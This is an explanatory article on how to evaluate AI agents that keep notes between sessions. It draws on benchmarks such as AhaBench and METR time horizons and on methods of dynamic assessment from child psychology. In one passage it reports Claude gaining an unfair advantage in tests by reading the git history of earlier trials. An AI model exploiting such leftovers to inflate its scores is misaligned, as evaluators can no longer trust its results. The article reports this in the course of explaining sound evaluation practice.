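# Evaluating AI agents that improve by keeping notes between sessions

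## Agents that keep notes and tests that erase them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It might run a command, read the output, and edit a file, continuing until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Many agents now keep persistent notes, which are text or code that an agent saves in one session and can read in later ones. For example, a coding assistant may write down on Monday how a company's test suite behaves, then read that file when it starts work on Tuesday. It may then be able to do things it could not do on Monday, or do the same tasks differently, even though nobody has retrained the model.

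Most tests of AI agents erase the agent's notes before every task, so they measure how it performs without notes from earlier work. The people who use the agent, and the people it could harm, may be dealing with one that has accumulated months of notes. Those notes may improve its performance, worsen it or make little difference, depending on the agent, the notes and the work. Psychologists faced a similar problem in testing people, whose scores tend to rise when they take the same test twice and who differ in how much they benefit from teaching. Evaluators of AI agents can borrow several of the psychologists' methods.

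### The model, the harness and the session

During training, developers adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After release, ordinary use normally doesn't change the weights, but the context can change from one call to the next. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) that go into the model when it generates output. A fact can affect what the model does only if it is in the weights or the context.

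A model alone cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, the instructions and any stored notes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic harness that runs one command from the model at a time and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Because notes reach the model through the harness, an evaluator who removes them is testing a different agent from the one in use.

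A session is one run of an agent. While it lasts, the harness adds each command and each result to the context, and the model can take account of what happened ten steps earlier. When the session ends, everything that the agent did not save outside the model is lost. Anthropic's engineers, whom VentureBeat quotes, put it this way: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". (The word has a second use. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* a "session" is the permanent log of events, which outlives the run.)

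A long session can fill the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. Many harnesses then replace the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. This keeps one piece of work going but doesn't necessarily leave anything for the next. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's research, the company's definition of agent memory covers knowledge that Claude gains from experience and retains between sessions. It excludes compaction, changes to the weights, and learning within a single conversation.

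### What agents write down

The simplest persistent note is a text file in a folder that the agent can open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Each agent kept files of confirmed rules, hypotheses it had ruled out, and scripts worth reusing. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so anything an agent learned about a game was stored in its context or in those files.

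A list of lessons is shorter and more general than a record of individual events. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on three separate days. The agent can keep all three records or condense them into one line about the format the user prefers. Lessons can also come from failure, as in the Reflexion system, which stores an agent's written criticism of its own attempts.

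Some notes are programs. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves routines as runnable JavaScript once it has verified them, each with a plain-language description, and later combines them for new tasks. Other agents accumulate so many records that they need a way to search them. One common store turns each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings are close together. Du observes that this method can find the most similar records but not what caused what. A database can handle a precise request, such as finding every failure of one service in the past week, if someone has already designed its structure.

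Most working systems mix these forms, but the form still matters to an evaluator because sentences and programs fail differently. A model can weigh a doubtful sentence against the current situation, whereas a saved program runs without that check. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may replay a procedure from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits.

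### One note, from writing to use

Du describes memory as a loop. With words in place of Du's symbols, it comes to two lines:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Here π is the model with its instructions, R selects which part of memory to read, and U writes to memory and tidies it. The action depends on what R retrieves, and the next state of memory depends on the action, so one bad entry can cause errors for many steps. It helps an evaluator to split the loop into four steps at which a note can fail: writing, keeping, finding and using.

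In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Meta that gave agents up to 20 tasks in a row on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records. The script was a note between tasks rather than between sessions, since the conversation also continued throughout, but a file on disk can also survive the end of a session.

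Agents in the experiment wrote scripts like this one unprompted, partly to keep bulky output out of the context. An agent has to decide what to save before it knows what comes next, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of agent memory. Models differ widely in what they choose to save. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved its plans and the rules it had tested, and left out information that it could see anyway. Because the models themselves differed, the comparison does not establish that the shorter notes caused the better result.

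The script stayed unchanged in the agent's home directory, but other systems edit their notes. Anthropic offers a scheduled process called "dreaming". According to *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and revises the memories, either automatically or with a developer's approval. Revision can also lose information. Du imagines an agent whose harness repeatedly summarises its history over a week. An instruction from day one never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be missing by the third.

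In later tasks the agent found the script where it had left it. With a larger store, an agent can fail to find the right note even when it exists. Lorica describes one harness on Continual-ARC, a benchmark with recurring puzzles. The harness had stored a rule for every puzzle that came back, but it selected only six memory entries before seeing the task. The right rule was among them 40 of the 154 times (26%) that a puzzle came back and its rule was available.

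The agent ran the script again with the same fixed limit of 130, so the script would return an incomplete list from any longer address book. Froger and colleagues found that, across 1,574 runs, those that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked whether they had retrieved everything. The researchers rightly call this comparison observational, because they did not assign the two kinds of script at random. Scripts with a fixed limit may have come up more often in harder tasks or from weaker models.

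### Why benchmarks erase notes

Evaluators have good reasons for the reset. Anthropic's guide to evaluation recommends starting every trial (each attempt at a task) from a clean environment. Leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. Leftovers can also inflate scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the record of changes to the code, from earlier trials.

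Independence also simplifies the arithmetic. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. But if a bad note from task 3 spoils tasks 4 to 20, the 100 results provide less evidence than 100 independent results would, and the formula underestimates the standard error.

A reset also lets another laboratory run task 57 by itself. Without one, the result on task 57 depends on the 56 tasks before it and on their order, and two models that have gone through different histories no longer differ only in being different models. Ding and colleagues call the usual arrangement the episodic contract: the agent receives a task, works on it, answers and resets. They find it convenient "precisely because it makes the past irrelevant". That convenience extends to safety, since a designer who has checked the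 current prompt and the current permissions has checked nearly everything that can influence the agent. (Whether an agent's behaviour becomes less safe as its notes accumulate needs a test of its own.)

A proper reset removes more than the notes folder. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares two ways of running agents on a series of machine-learning research tasks. In the stateful run, the agent resumes the same session and workspace from task to task. In the stateless run, every task gets a new session and a clean workspace, with no transcript, files, code or running processes from earlier tasks. Both runs use the same tasks, model, time limit and grading, so a difference in score reflects earlier experience and chance variation between runs.

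In the same passage, Anthropic's guide also advises that the agent in the test should work roughly as it does in production. A note-keeping agent can't do that if the evaluator wipes everything before each task. Froger and colleagues instead reset before each sequence of tasks. The tasks within a sequence share everything, and the researchers repeat the whole sequence several times. This leaves fewer independent units, since their 420 coding tasks form only 11 sequences.

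### What a memoryless test measures

For a fixed model, harness and kind of task, P(k) is the probability that the agent succeeds on a new task of that kind after k sessions of earlier experience. A memoryless test estimates P(0), so it understates the deployed agent's chance of success only if P(k) is higher than P(0) for the values of k that the deployment allows.

The condition can fail in several ways. If the operator wipes the agent after every job, k stays at zero and the memoryless test is the right one. If the notes are irrelevant to the new task, or the harness never retrieves them, P(k) does not change. Notes can also do harm, in which case the memoryless test overstates the agent's performance. In experiments by Froger and colleagues, two of three leading models stayed close to their memoryless scores, while the third, DeepSeek v4 Pro, lost 5.9 percentage points on average.

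An evaluator who reports P(10) also has to report what went into the notes, because ten sessions in one company's codebase give an agent different experience from ten sessions of unrelated errands. Which k to look at depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To estimate how useful an agent will be over a year, an evaluator can average P(k) over that year's sessions. Someone worried about a dangerous ability has more reason to look for the highest achievable P(k), since a single success may be enough to cause the harm.

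Adding a thousand tasks to a memoryless test would narrow the uncertainty about P(0) but not about P(10). *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn as they go, defines a stateless system as one whose response depends only on the current task, π(x), and a stateful system as one whose response depends on the task and the whole history before it, π(x, H). It notes that, by this definition, a stateless system cannot improve from one task to the next.

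Discussions of agents that "learn on the job" often fail to distinguish performance on day one, P(0), performance after k sessions, P(k), and the average speed of improvement over those sessions, (P(k) − P(0)) / k. In an invented example, agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks on day one and 62% after 20 sessions, while agent B goes from 40% to 70%. B improves by an average of 1.5 percentage points per session and A by 0.1. If both improve at a constant rate, B catches up with A after about 14 sessions, so a company that starts a fresh agent every week and a company that keeps one for a year could reasonably choose differently. Real improvement may not be steady, and an agent may learn most of what it will ever learn in its first session or two.

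A high score is therefore weak evidence of learning. As Lorica remarks, an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. Such an agent can gain at most 5 more percentage points. An agent whose score rises steeply may still have low ability, because it may have started with a very low score.

### Newcomers, contractors and maintainers

The distinction matters for the best-known measure of agent ability, the time horizon reported by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR gives each agent six independent runs at every task. The human experts who set the times are also new to the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a person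 with "low or no prior context", such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could complete in two hours.

Both sides of the comparison are thus measured at k = 0. METR concludes that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The implication for agents is less clear. If notes could help an agent as much as familiarity helps an employee, a horizon measured without memory would understate what the agent can do once it has settled in.

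Familiarity seems to help people a great deal. Kwa and colleagues, who developed the measure at METR, took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue contained two separate problems, which made six tasks. They timed the repository's maintainers on the tasks and also paid outside contractors to attempt them. Four tasks have times for both groups. The maintainers graded the contractors' work from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means good enough to merge despite small blemishes and 0.25 means it still needed changes.

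| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Kwa and colleagues tried three models from 2024 on the same issues. The models succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, and less often than expected from the maintainers' times.

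Samuel Albanie built a forecast on these numbers in a comment on the paper. He argued that models can take in documents far faster than people can, but that their harnesses do not give them the old discussions, plans, emails and records of earlier work on the same machine that a new employee gets. He called this unused material a "context overhang" and expected agents to gain at least most of the human benefit once they had access to it. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter than those on which it succeeds half the time. If notes made a familiar job in effect ten times shorter, using 10 as a round figure for the human benefit, the paper's curve implies that an agent's success rate would rise from 50% to between 86% and 91%.

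There is very little evidence for that "if". The comparison covers only four tasks, and three of the maintainers' times are five minutes, so a difference of one minute shifts the ratio considerably. One contractor fixed a slight variant of the original problem. The maintainers and contractors were also different people, and nobody timed the same person before and after learning the codebase. As Albanie notes, METR may simply have hired staff who are quick at this sort of work.

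Even a firm result about people would not settle the question for agents, because contractors and models lack different things on day one. The contractors often did not know the tools, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data files). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Part of what onboarding gives a person is therefore already in the model's weights. The model would have to get the rest from notes, so it would depend on a harness to pick the right six entries out of a folder, which an employee who learns a codebase does not need. Albanie's forecast of faster growth does not test his explanation either. OpenAI's o3 did land above the long-run trend in the paper, but METR had given it no earlier sessions to draw on, so onboarding cannot have been the cause.

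Running an agent on the same tasks with and without its earlier experience would settle the question for that agent.

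## Choosing between a retest and graded hints

Comparing an agent's performance with and without its notes shows how much it has learned from its own work. An evaluator can also test how well the agent does with a hint, a worked example or an expert's procedure. The two results can differ widely. An agent may learn nothing useful from fifty sessions and still succeed at once when a skilled user tells it where to look.

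Psychologists measure both things in people through dynamic assessment, which is testing that includes teaching or help in order to measure how a person learns. The theory goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *Investigating Primary School Children's Creative Potential Through Dynamic Assessment* quotes a definition in which "independent problem solving" shows a child's actual level, and the potential level is what the child reaches with guidance from an adult or a more capable classmate. Vygotsky called the distance between these levels the zone of proximal development. An ordinary test would give the same score to two children who each solve 8 of 20 problems alone, even if one solves 10 and the other 16 when an adult asks them leading questions.

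*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on defining machine intelligence, calls ordinary intelligence tests static because they measure what someone knows and can solve on the day. A person with a great capacity to learn may do badly on a static test for lack of schooling. A memoryless test of an agent is also static, but the point about schooling applies less directly because the model already has general knowledge from training. A dynamic test for agents should teach information that a newcomer lacks, such as the details of one codebase or customer, or invented material that cannot have been in any model's training data.

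### Test, train, retest

In the test-train-retest format, the learner takes a test without help, receives teaching, then takes a comparable test, again without help. The score is either the second result or the rise from the first to the second. *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023) points out that some versions skip the first test. Those versions measure only how well a child does after teaching.

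Milton Budoff in the United States coached children on puzzles between two sittings of a test. Jürgen Guthke in Germany built standardised "learning tests". Reuven Feuerstein in Israel let the examiner adapt the teaching to each child. He also wanted to identify faulty thinking processes that teachers could then correct, according to *Dynamic assessment* (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018).

A Dutch test shows why the choice of material matters. Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, describe a computer game that teaches children to match speech sounds with unfamiliar Hebrew letters. The children then have three minutes to read as many common Dutch words as they can in the new letters. None of them could have done this beforehand, so their scores depend heavily on what they picked up in the game. (A child who already reads Dutch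 well probably still has an advantage in guessing the words.)

Some of the rise between the two tests comes from familiarity with the test and would happen without any teaching.

### Graduated prompts

Joseph Campione and Ann Brown built the teaching into the test item. The child first tries a problem alone. If the answer is wrong, the examiner gives hints from a fixed series, each more explicit than the last, until the child gets the problem right or the hints run out. A child who needs more hints gets a lower score. The child then gets transfer items, which are new problems that call for the same rules in less and less familiar forms. These help distinguish a child who has understood the rule from one who has only followed directions.

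Dixon and colleagues include a test in which six-year-olds learn to read made-up words such as "vop", "vope" and "vopping". A child has to read five out of six words the examiner hasn't taught before moving on to the next spelling rule. If the child fails, the examiner teaches the rule again more explicitly.

In a retest, the evaluator gives every learner about the same amount of teaching and then measures the result. With graduated prompts, the evaluator sets the result in advance and measures how much teaching each learner needs to reach it. A retest therefore suits users who want to know how good an AI agent will be after a month, while graduated prompts suit those who want to know how much they will have to explain.

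### What the scores predict in children

Dynamic assessment takes longer than an ordinary test, so it has to predict something the ordinary test misses. In *Dynamic Testing*, Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998) compared each of the main approaches with what its supporters had promised, above all that it could measure the potential to learn. According to Hahm's slides on the review, also titled *Dynamic Testing*, the case against static tests is that the skills they measure depend on education and upbringing as well as on ability.

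In 2008, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of school achievement. Dixon and colleagues report that dynamic and static scores correlated about equally well with later achievement. But when researchers put both scores into one statistical model, the dynamic score explained some differences between children that the static score had missed. This held for mathematics, reading, writing, non-verbal reasoning and awareness of speech sounds. Wood and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the same review as showing that dynamic tests predict better than static ones. The safer reading is that a dynamic test is useful alongside a static test, but it's doubtful that it can replace one.

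Dixon and colleagues found 18 studies, with a median of 120 children, that measured how much a dynamic score improved predictions of later reading after accounting for static scores. The dynamic score explained a further 1% to 21% of the variation in how accurately children read words, and typically 1% to 9% of the variation in how fluently they read them. If static tests explained 40% of the variation in accuracy, adding a dynamic test would raise that to between 41% and 61%. A gain at the bottom of that range would hardly justify an extra half-hour per child.

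The best evidence for choosing between the formats is the meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, which covers 192 correlations from 35 studies of children aged about 4 to 10. Scores from graded hints had an average correlation of 0.54 with word reading, and scores from the teach-and-retest format 0.36. Squared, these are about 29% and 13% of the variation. There are several reasons to be cautious about this advantage for hints. These are plain correlations, so they do not show what either format adds to an ordinary test. In 76 of the 192 cases, the children took the reading test at about the same time as the dynamic one, so those correlations do not show whether the scores predict later reading. The formats also came mostly from different studies that tested different skills, and the skill tested made a large difference. Tests of reading whole words had a correlation of 0.56, compared with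 0.32 for tests of matching sounds to symbols. An earlier review found no difference between the formats in how well they identified children with reading disorders.

Teachers can also skip the teaching session and measure a pupil every week instead. In *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring*, Caffrey compared the two methods in 25 kindergartners and 95 first-graders. The pupils took a dynamic test, a single session with help, in the autumn and short reading tests every week from December to April. Among the first-graders, the dynamic test made the largest separate contribution to predicting how well they could read single words and made-up words in spring. For reading fluency, the starting level on the weekly tests and the rate of improvement over five weeks contributed more. In kindergarten, the starting level on the weekly tests contributed most for all four outcomes.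 The two methods therefore picked up partly different things, and an evaluator of agents has no reason to assume that either can replace the other.

Elliott and colleagues raise a more basic problem with prediction. They imagine Olivia, who is struggling at school but whose dynamic assessment shows a lot of untapped potential. If her school keeps teaching her the same way, she will probably keep struggling, and the prediction will fail even if the assessment was right. A score earned with help predicts later performance only if the help continues. The same is true of an agent that does well with an expert's hints but is then used by people who have no expert to help.

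### Cost, tester bias and loose scripts

According to Dixon and colleagues, Grigorenko and Sternberg criticized the tests in 1998 for vague concepts, doubtful measurement properties and the time they take. Legg and Hutter add that a tester who interacts more with the person has more opportunity to bias the result. For example, a tester who expects a child to do well may give a more helpful hint without noticing.

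A fixed script reduces that bias but changes what the test measures. *Fine-Grained Assessment of Children's Text Comprehension Skills* contrasts scripted help with help that a teacher improvises in response to the pupil. Scripted help takes less time and makes results comparable across pupils. Improvised help is meant to draw out the best performance each pupil can reach. An evaluator who wants to rank ten agents should therefore script the hints. An evaluator looking for the most dangerous thing a single agent can do has good reason to let an expert improvise, even though nobody could repeat the session exactly.

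Legg and Hutter reply to the objections that a machine could play the tester. A program can give every agent the same hint in the same words and keep a complete record, and it doesn't get tired. Wood and colleagues found that children's scores on dynamic tests had an average correlation with word reading of 0.39 when the test was on a computer and 0.51 when it was in person, which was not a significant difference. But the interval around the in-person figure runs from 0.23 to 0.91, so they could have missed a sizeable difference.

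A machine tester does not settle which hints to write, or what it means that an agent needed three of them. It can also have its own biases, for example if a language model grades the answers and gives higher marks to explanations in its own style. Decades after Feuerstein, it is still unclear how much knowing a child's score helps anyone. Elliott and colleagues conclude that support for using dynamic assessment to guide teaching still comes mainly from case studies. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* finds some evidence that dynamic tests predict outcomes, but less evidence that using the results helps pupils. Evaluators of agents are in a better position, because they can often give the help and see within a day whether it worked.

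### Five levels of help for an agent

An evaluator can test an agent at each level of help separately by taking one memory snapshot (a frozen copy of the agent's notes), starting a fresh copy of the agent from it for each level, and running every level on every task. The agent carries over no earlier hints or failed attempts unless the evaluator keeps them. A child who has heard the third hint has also heard the first two and has already failed the problem three times, so the examiner can never find out how that child would have done with the third hint from the start.

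In an invented example, an agent has to find out why a company's nightly data job failed and fix it. There are 40 such tasks, each run once at each of five levels of help, for a total of 200 runs. Each level includes the help from the levels below it.

| Level | Help that comes with the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 1 | Advice to read the job's log before changing any code | 14 of 40 (35%) |
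| 2 | The kind of fault to look for | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| 3 | A worked solution to a similar failure | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 4 | An expert's full procedure for this kind of failure | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Campione and Brown's score, the number of hints needed, is easy to compute if every task that the agent solves at one level is also solved at all higher levels. Then 12 tasks need no hint, 2 need one, 8 need two, 8 need three and 6 need four. The 4 tasks that the agent never solves count as five. The average is

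(0 × 12 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 40 = 86 / 40 = 2.15 hints.

Adding up the failure rates at the five levels gives the same number: 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 2.15. This method is more practical because it still works when one copy happens to solve a task at level 2 and another copy fails it at level 3.

The average does not show which hints helped, which is the most useful part of the result. Suppose a second agent solves 30%, 55%, 75%, 80% and 85% of the tasks at the five levels, for an average of 1.75 hints. Without hints, it scores the same as the first agent. But one line of advice about the log raises its score by 25 points, so it must already have been able to repair many of these faults but was starting in the wrong place. Its users could add that line to its instructions immediately. The first agent reaches 75% only after somebody writes out a worked solution.

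None of this shows that either agent has learned anything, since the help was in the context the whole time. To test for learning, the evaluator compares three groups of copies on 40 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, in new sessions and without hints. The first group keeps its notes from working through the original 40 tasks with the full procedure, the second keeps its notes from working through them without hints, and the third starts with no notes.

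Suppose the copies without notes solve 30% of the new tasks, those that practised without the procedure solve 40%, and those that practised with it solve 70%. Agents that can consult the procedure during the test solve 90%. Practice alone then added 10 points, and teaching added another 30. Agents get the last 20 points only while they have the procedure.

The evaluator should also read the notes. If the agent has copied the expert's procedure word for word, its users will still benefit on the next job of the same kind, and the 70% is a fair forecast of its performance there. But the score gives little evidence about whether the agent could have worked out such a procedure by itself. Transfer items can test how well the copied text helps on other tasks. Some might present the same fault in a different system, and others might change the task so that one step of the procedure is wrong and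 an agent that follows its notes blindly will fail.

### AhaBench

The benchmark *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts much of this design into practice. It simulates three kinds of long collaboration with a person, in which the agent solves a series of mysteries, learns computations from a teacher, or runs a vending-machine business for a year.

The mysteries come closest to graded hints. Each begins with an incomplete story, and the agent can ask up to 20 questions to find out what happened. A second language model that knows the solution gives yes-or-no or other short answers. A grader awards up to 70 points for how much of the hidden explanation the agent has found and up to 30 for asking few questions. In one story, a complete answer has to connect a failed rescue, an object that someone misidentified, a statement about the river and what the person finally realised, so naming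 the object alone earns only some of the points.

An agent meets seven stories in a row. With the first, it sees a complete model dialogue of questions and answers about the story. With the next five, it sees only the first 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 turns of such a dialogue, and with the seventh it sees none. After each story, the agent receives a record of the official solution, the model dialogue, its own guess and its score, and it keeps access to these records. In a separate "cold" run, the agent gets only the seventh story. The researchers rotated the order so that each story came last once, and repeated this three times in each of four languages, which makes 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 pairs of runs per model.

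| Model | Cold | After six stories | Gain | 95% interval | Average gain with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.62 | 44.42 | +2.80 | −2.55 to +9.76 | 38.87 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.49 | 37.06 | +12.57 | +7.42 to +20.00 | 50.06 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.21 | 36.29 | +4.08 | −0.84 to +9.75 | 42.52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.38 | 18.54 | −3.84 | −22.45 to +4.34 | 48.32 |
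| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.40 | 15.33 | +5.93 | −1.33 to +14.26 | 56.53 |

Only Qwen 3.6 Plus made a gain that chance is unlikely to explain. Its gain stays between 9.44 and 14.03 points when any one of the seven stories is left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview finished with the highest score but gained little, since it was already the best without experience. The other models may also have made smaller gains. With only seven stories, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 to 15 points, so it could easily miss a true gain of 5 points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, only 37 of the 84 pairs were usable. Some runs produced no result that the researchers could grade, for instance because a safety filter had blocked a violent story.

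The last column shows how much higher the models scored with hints than in cold runs. Cheng and colleagues call the difference between this figure and the final gain the withdrawal gap. For Qwen 3.6 Plus it is 50.06 − 12.57 = 37.49 points, so the model kept about a quarter of its advantage. The gap is between 36 and 52 points for all five models. Most of the lost points were for explanation. Agents repeated an idea the host had already rejected, or stopped after one plausible twist and left the rest of the story unexplained.

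At least part of the gap reflects the loss of the hints rather than a failure to learn. The hints gave away facts about the current story, so even an agent that had become a perfect questioner would lose something without them. The comparison with the cold run is fairer, because neither run has a hint for the story in question. However, the records that helped Qwen 3.6 Plus gain 12.57 points contained official solutions and model dialogues that somebody else had prepared, so the agent did not have to decide what to write down. The gain shows that it could benefit from good worked examples, but not that it would have produced similarly useful notes by itself.

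The second part of AhaBench, on computations, compares two levels of help. The agent attempts a mathematical problem, then receives either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It is then given a new input that requires the same computation. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the 50 new inputs after receiving the explanation and code, and 6% after receiving the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34% respectively, and the gap was at least 32 percentage points for all seven models.

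Two details make these gaps less dramatic. First, an attempt that ended without an answer, for example because the two hours ran out, counted as wrong. On the tasks that GPT-5.4 answered in all conditions, it scored 56.5% with no teaching, 73.9% after seeing only the answer and 95.7% after full teaching, so the answer alone helped somewhat. Second, the explanation and code stayed in the context during the new task. An agent could succeed by running the teacher's program on a different number, and Cheng and colleagues cannot yet separate the value of the code from that of the explanation. Compared with the invented example, this part has the levels of help but no test after the help is removed.

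The agent running the vending business gets no hints. For each decision it sees the state of the business and short summaries of up to eight recent steps, so it has to learn from the consequences of its own actions. The final balance was a poor guide to how the year had gone. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended with an average profit of $495, but its average balance over the year was −$10 because it kept buying products that did not fit the machine. Three of its five runs later found a workable way to stock the machine, and two went bankrupt. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had similar average balances, but GPT-5.4's daily earnings rose from $5.69 in the first three months to $7.67 in the last three, while Kimi K2.6's fell from $5.89 to $2.86.

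A company would want to know about those trends, but they don't measure learning. A business with more cash can buy more stock, so its earnings may rise even if its manager has learned nothing. Cheng and colleagues propose a test that would settle this by copying the agent. The test saves the state of the business just before restocking and gives one of two copies a rule about which products fit. Both copies have the same cash, inventory, pending orders and future customers, so any later difference in profit comes from the rule or from chance. They also suggest giving some copies an irrelevant or false rule of the same length, in case any extra text changes the result.

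AhaBench also puts Legg and Hutter's idea of a machine tester into practice. GPT-5.4 both answered the agents' questions and graded their explanations. People checked 100 randomly chosen runs without knowing the grades, and their scores differed from the model's by 1.75 points on average. Bias from the tester therefore seems small here. The benchmark is still expensive, at about $50,000 in model fees for one full pass. Someone testing a new kind of memory can reuse the recorded first six stories and run only the last one, which takes 84 episodes instead of 672. By late 2026 the models in the study were no longer the strongest available, so the scores may be a poor guide to current agents.

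### Help that comes from the harness

A harness can help an agent as much as a teacher can. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 100% when it ran inside AVO, a harness that NVIDIA had first used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. The agent completed all 183 levels of 25 games. AVO gives the model tools and a persistent memory. It also has a supervisor that monitors overall progress and can intervene when the work stalls, much like an examiner giving graded hints.

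The result shows that the harness matters. Testing Claude Opus 5 only under the conditions that produced the 30% score would have underestimated what it could do by 70 percentage points. But the two scores do not show how much of that difference came from what the agent learned by itself. NVIDIA's engineers supplied the tools and the supervisor. The agent presumably worked out the rules of the games during play, and some of the 70 points may come from having a place to store those rules.

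Two more runs would help separate these contributions. One would use AVO but erase the memory before every level, and the other would use the simpler harness but let the agent keep notes. If AVO without memory scored 70% and the simpler harness with notes scored 35%, notes would be worth 30 points in AVO but only 5 in the simpler harness, perhaps because the supervisor makes the agent reread them. The amount the agent had learned would then depend on the harness, so the evaluator would have to report the gain for the harness that people will use.

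### Matching the format to the decision

A company that wants to know whether an agent will be better in six months should use a retest. The agent does the kind of work the company does and keeps whatever notes it chooses. It receives no more help than the company's staff would give it, because a hint from an outside expert would distort the measurement. If the agent comes with a supervisor like AVO's, the supervisor should stay active in both the stateful and the stateless run.

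Graded hints are better when the evaluator wants to know what a skilled person could get the agent to do. This is especially true for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will guide the agent. The evaluator should then ask which levels of help an attacker could supply. An agent that needs an expert's full procedure to carry out an attack adds little to what an expert can already do, although it may save the expert weeks of work. It could be much more dangerous when used by someone who found the procedure online but does not understand it. If the agent succeeds after one vague hint, almost anyone could supply the help it needs.

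Hints are also quicker to test because two hundred fresh copies of the agent can run at once, while the sessions in a retest have to run in order. The highest level of help is therefore worth testing before starting a long retest. If even an expert's full procedure does not raise the agent's score, the agent's own notes on that procedure probably won't either, and a flat result after twenty sessions would be weak evidence about its ability to learn. If the procedure raises the score from 30% to 90%, the tasks contain something worth writing down, and the retest can show whether the agent finds it without being told.

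## Building a sequence of tasks with something to learn

A retest needs a series of tasks in which earlier work can help with later work, and ordinary benchmarks rarely supply one. Parth Asawa, who leads the project behind *Continual Learning Bench*, says the question he heard most often was why he didn't chain existing benchmark questions together. He gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, where solving problem 1 hardly helps with problem 2 because a solver can't learn anything from one that is useful in the other.

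If earlier tasks in a chain teach nothing useful for later ones, an agent with an excellent memory and an agent with none would score about the same. A gain of zero could then mean that the agent cannot learn or that there was nothing to learn. Such a chain can still reveal harm, since irrelevant notes may distract an agent. To find out whether carrying experience forward helps or hurts, Froger and colleagues chained ordinary benchmark tasks that share a phone or a code repository. They could use only 95 of the 160 tasks in one set, because the other 65 did not fit into an order in which completing one task never spoils a later one.

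### Room to improve, shared structure and feedback

*Continual Learning Bench* includes a sequence only if it meets three conditions. One is headroom, which means that the agent's first scores must be well below the maximum and that the knowledge it lacks must be specific to the sequence. Which table of one company's database holds the prices is specific enough, but the query language SQL is not, because the next model may already know more of it. Asawa's ideal is a benchmark on which a stronger model outscores a weaker one only if it also learns better. Real tasks probably fall short of that, since a stronger model also explores faster.

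The tasks must also share a structure that the instructions don't reveal, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. Finally, the early tasks must produce feedback, such as error messages, failed tests or scores, from which an agent can infer that structure.

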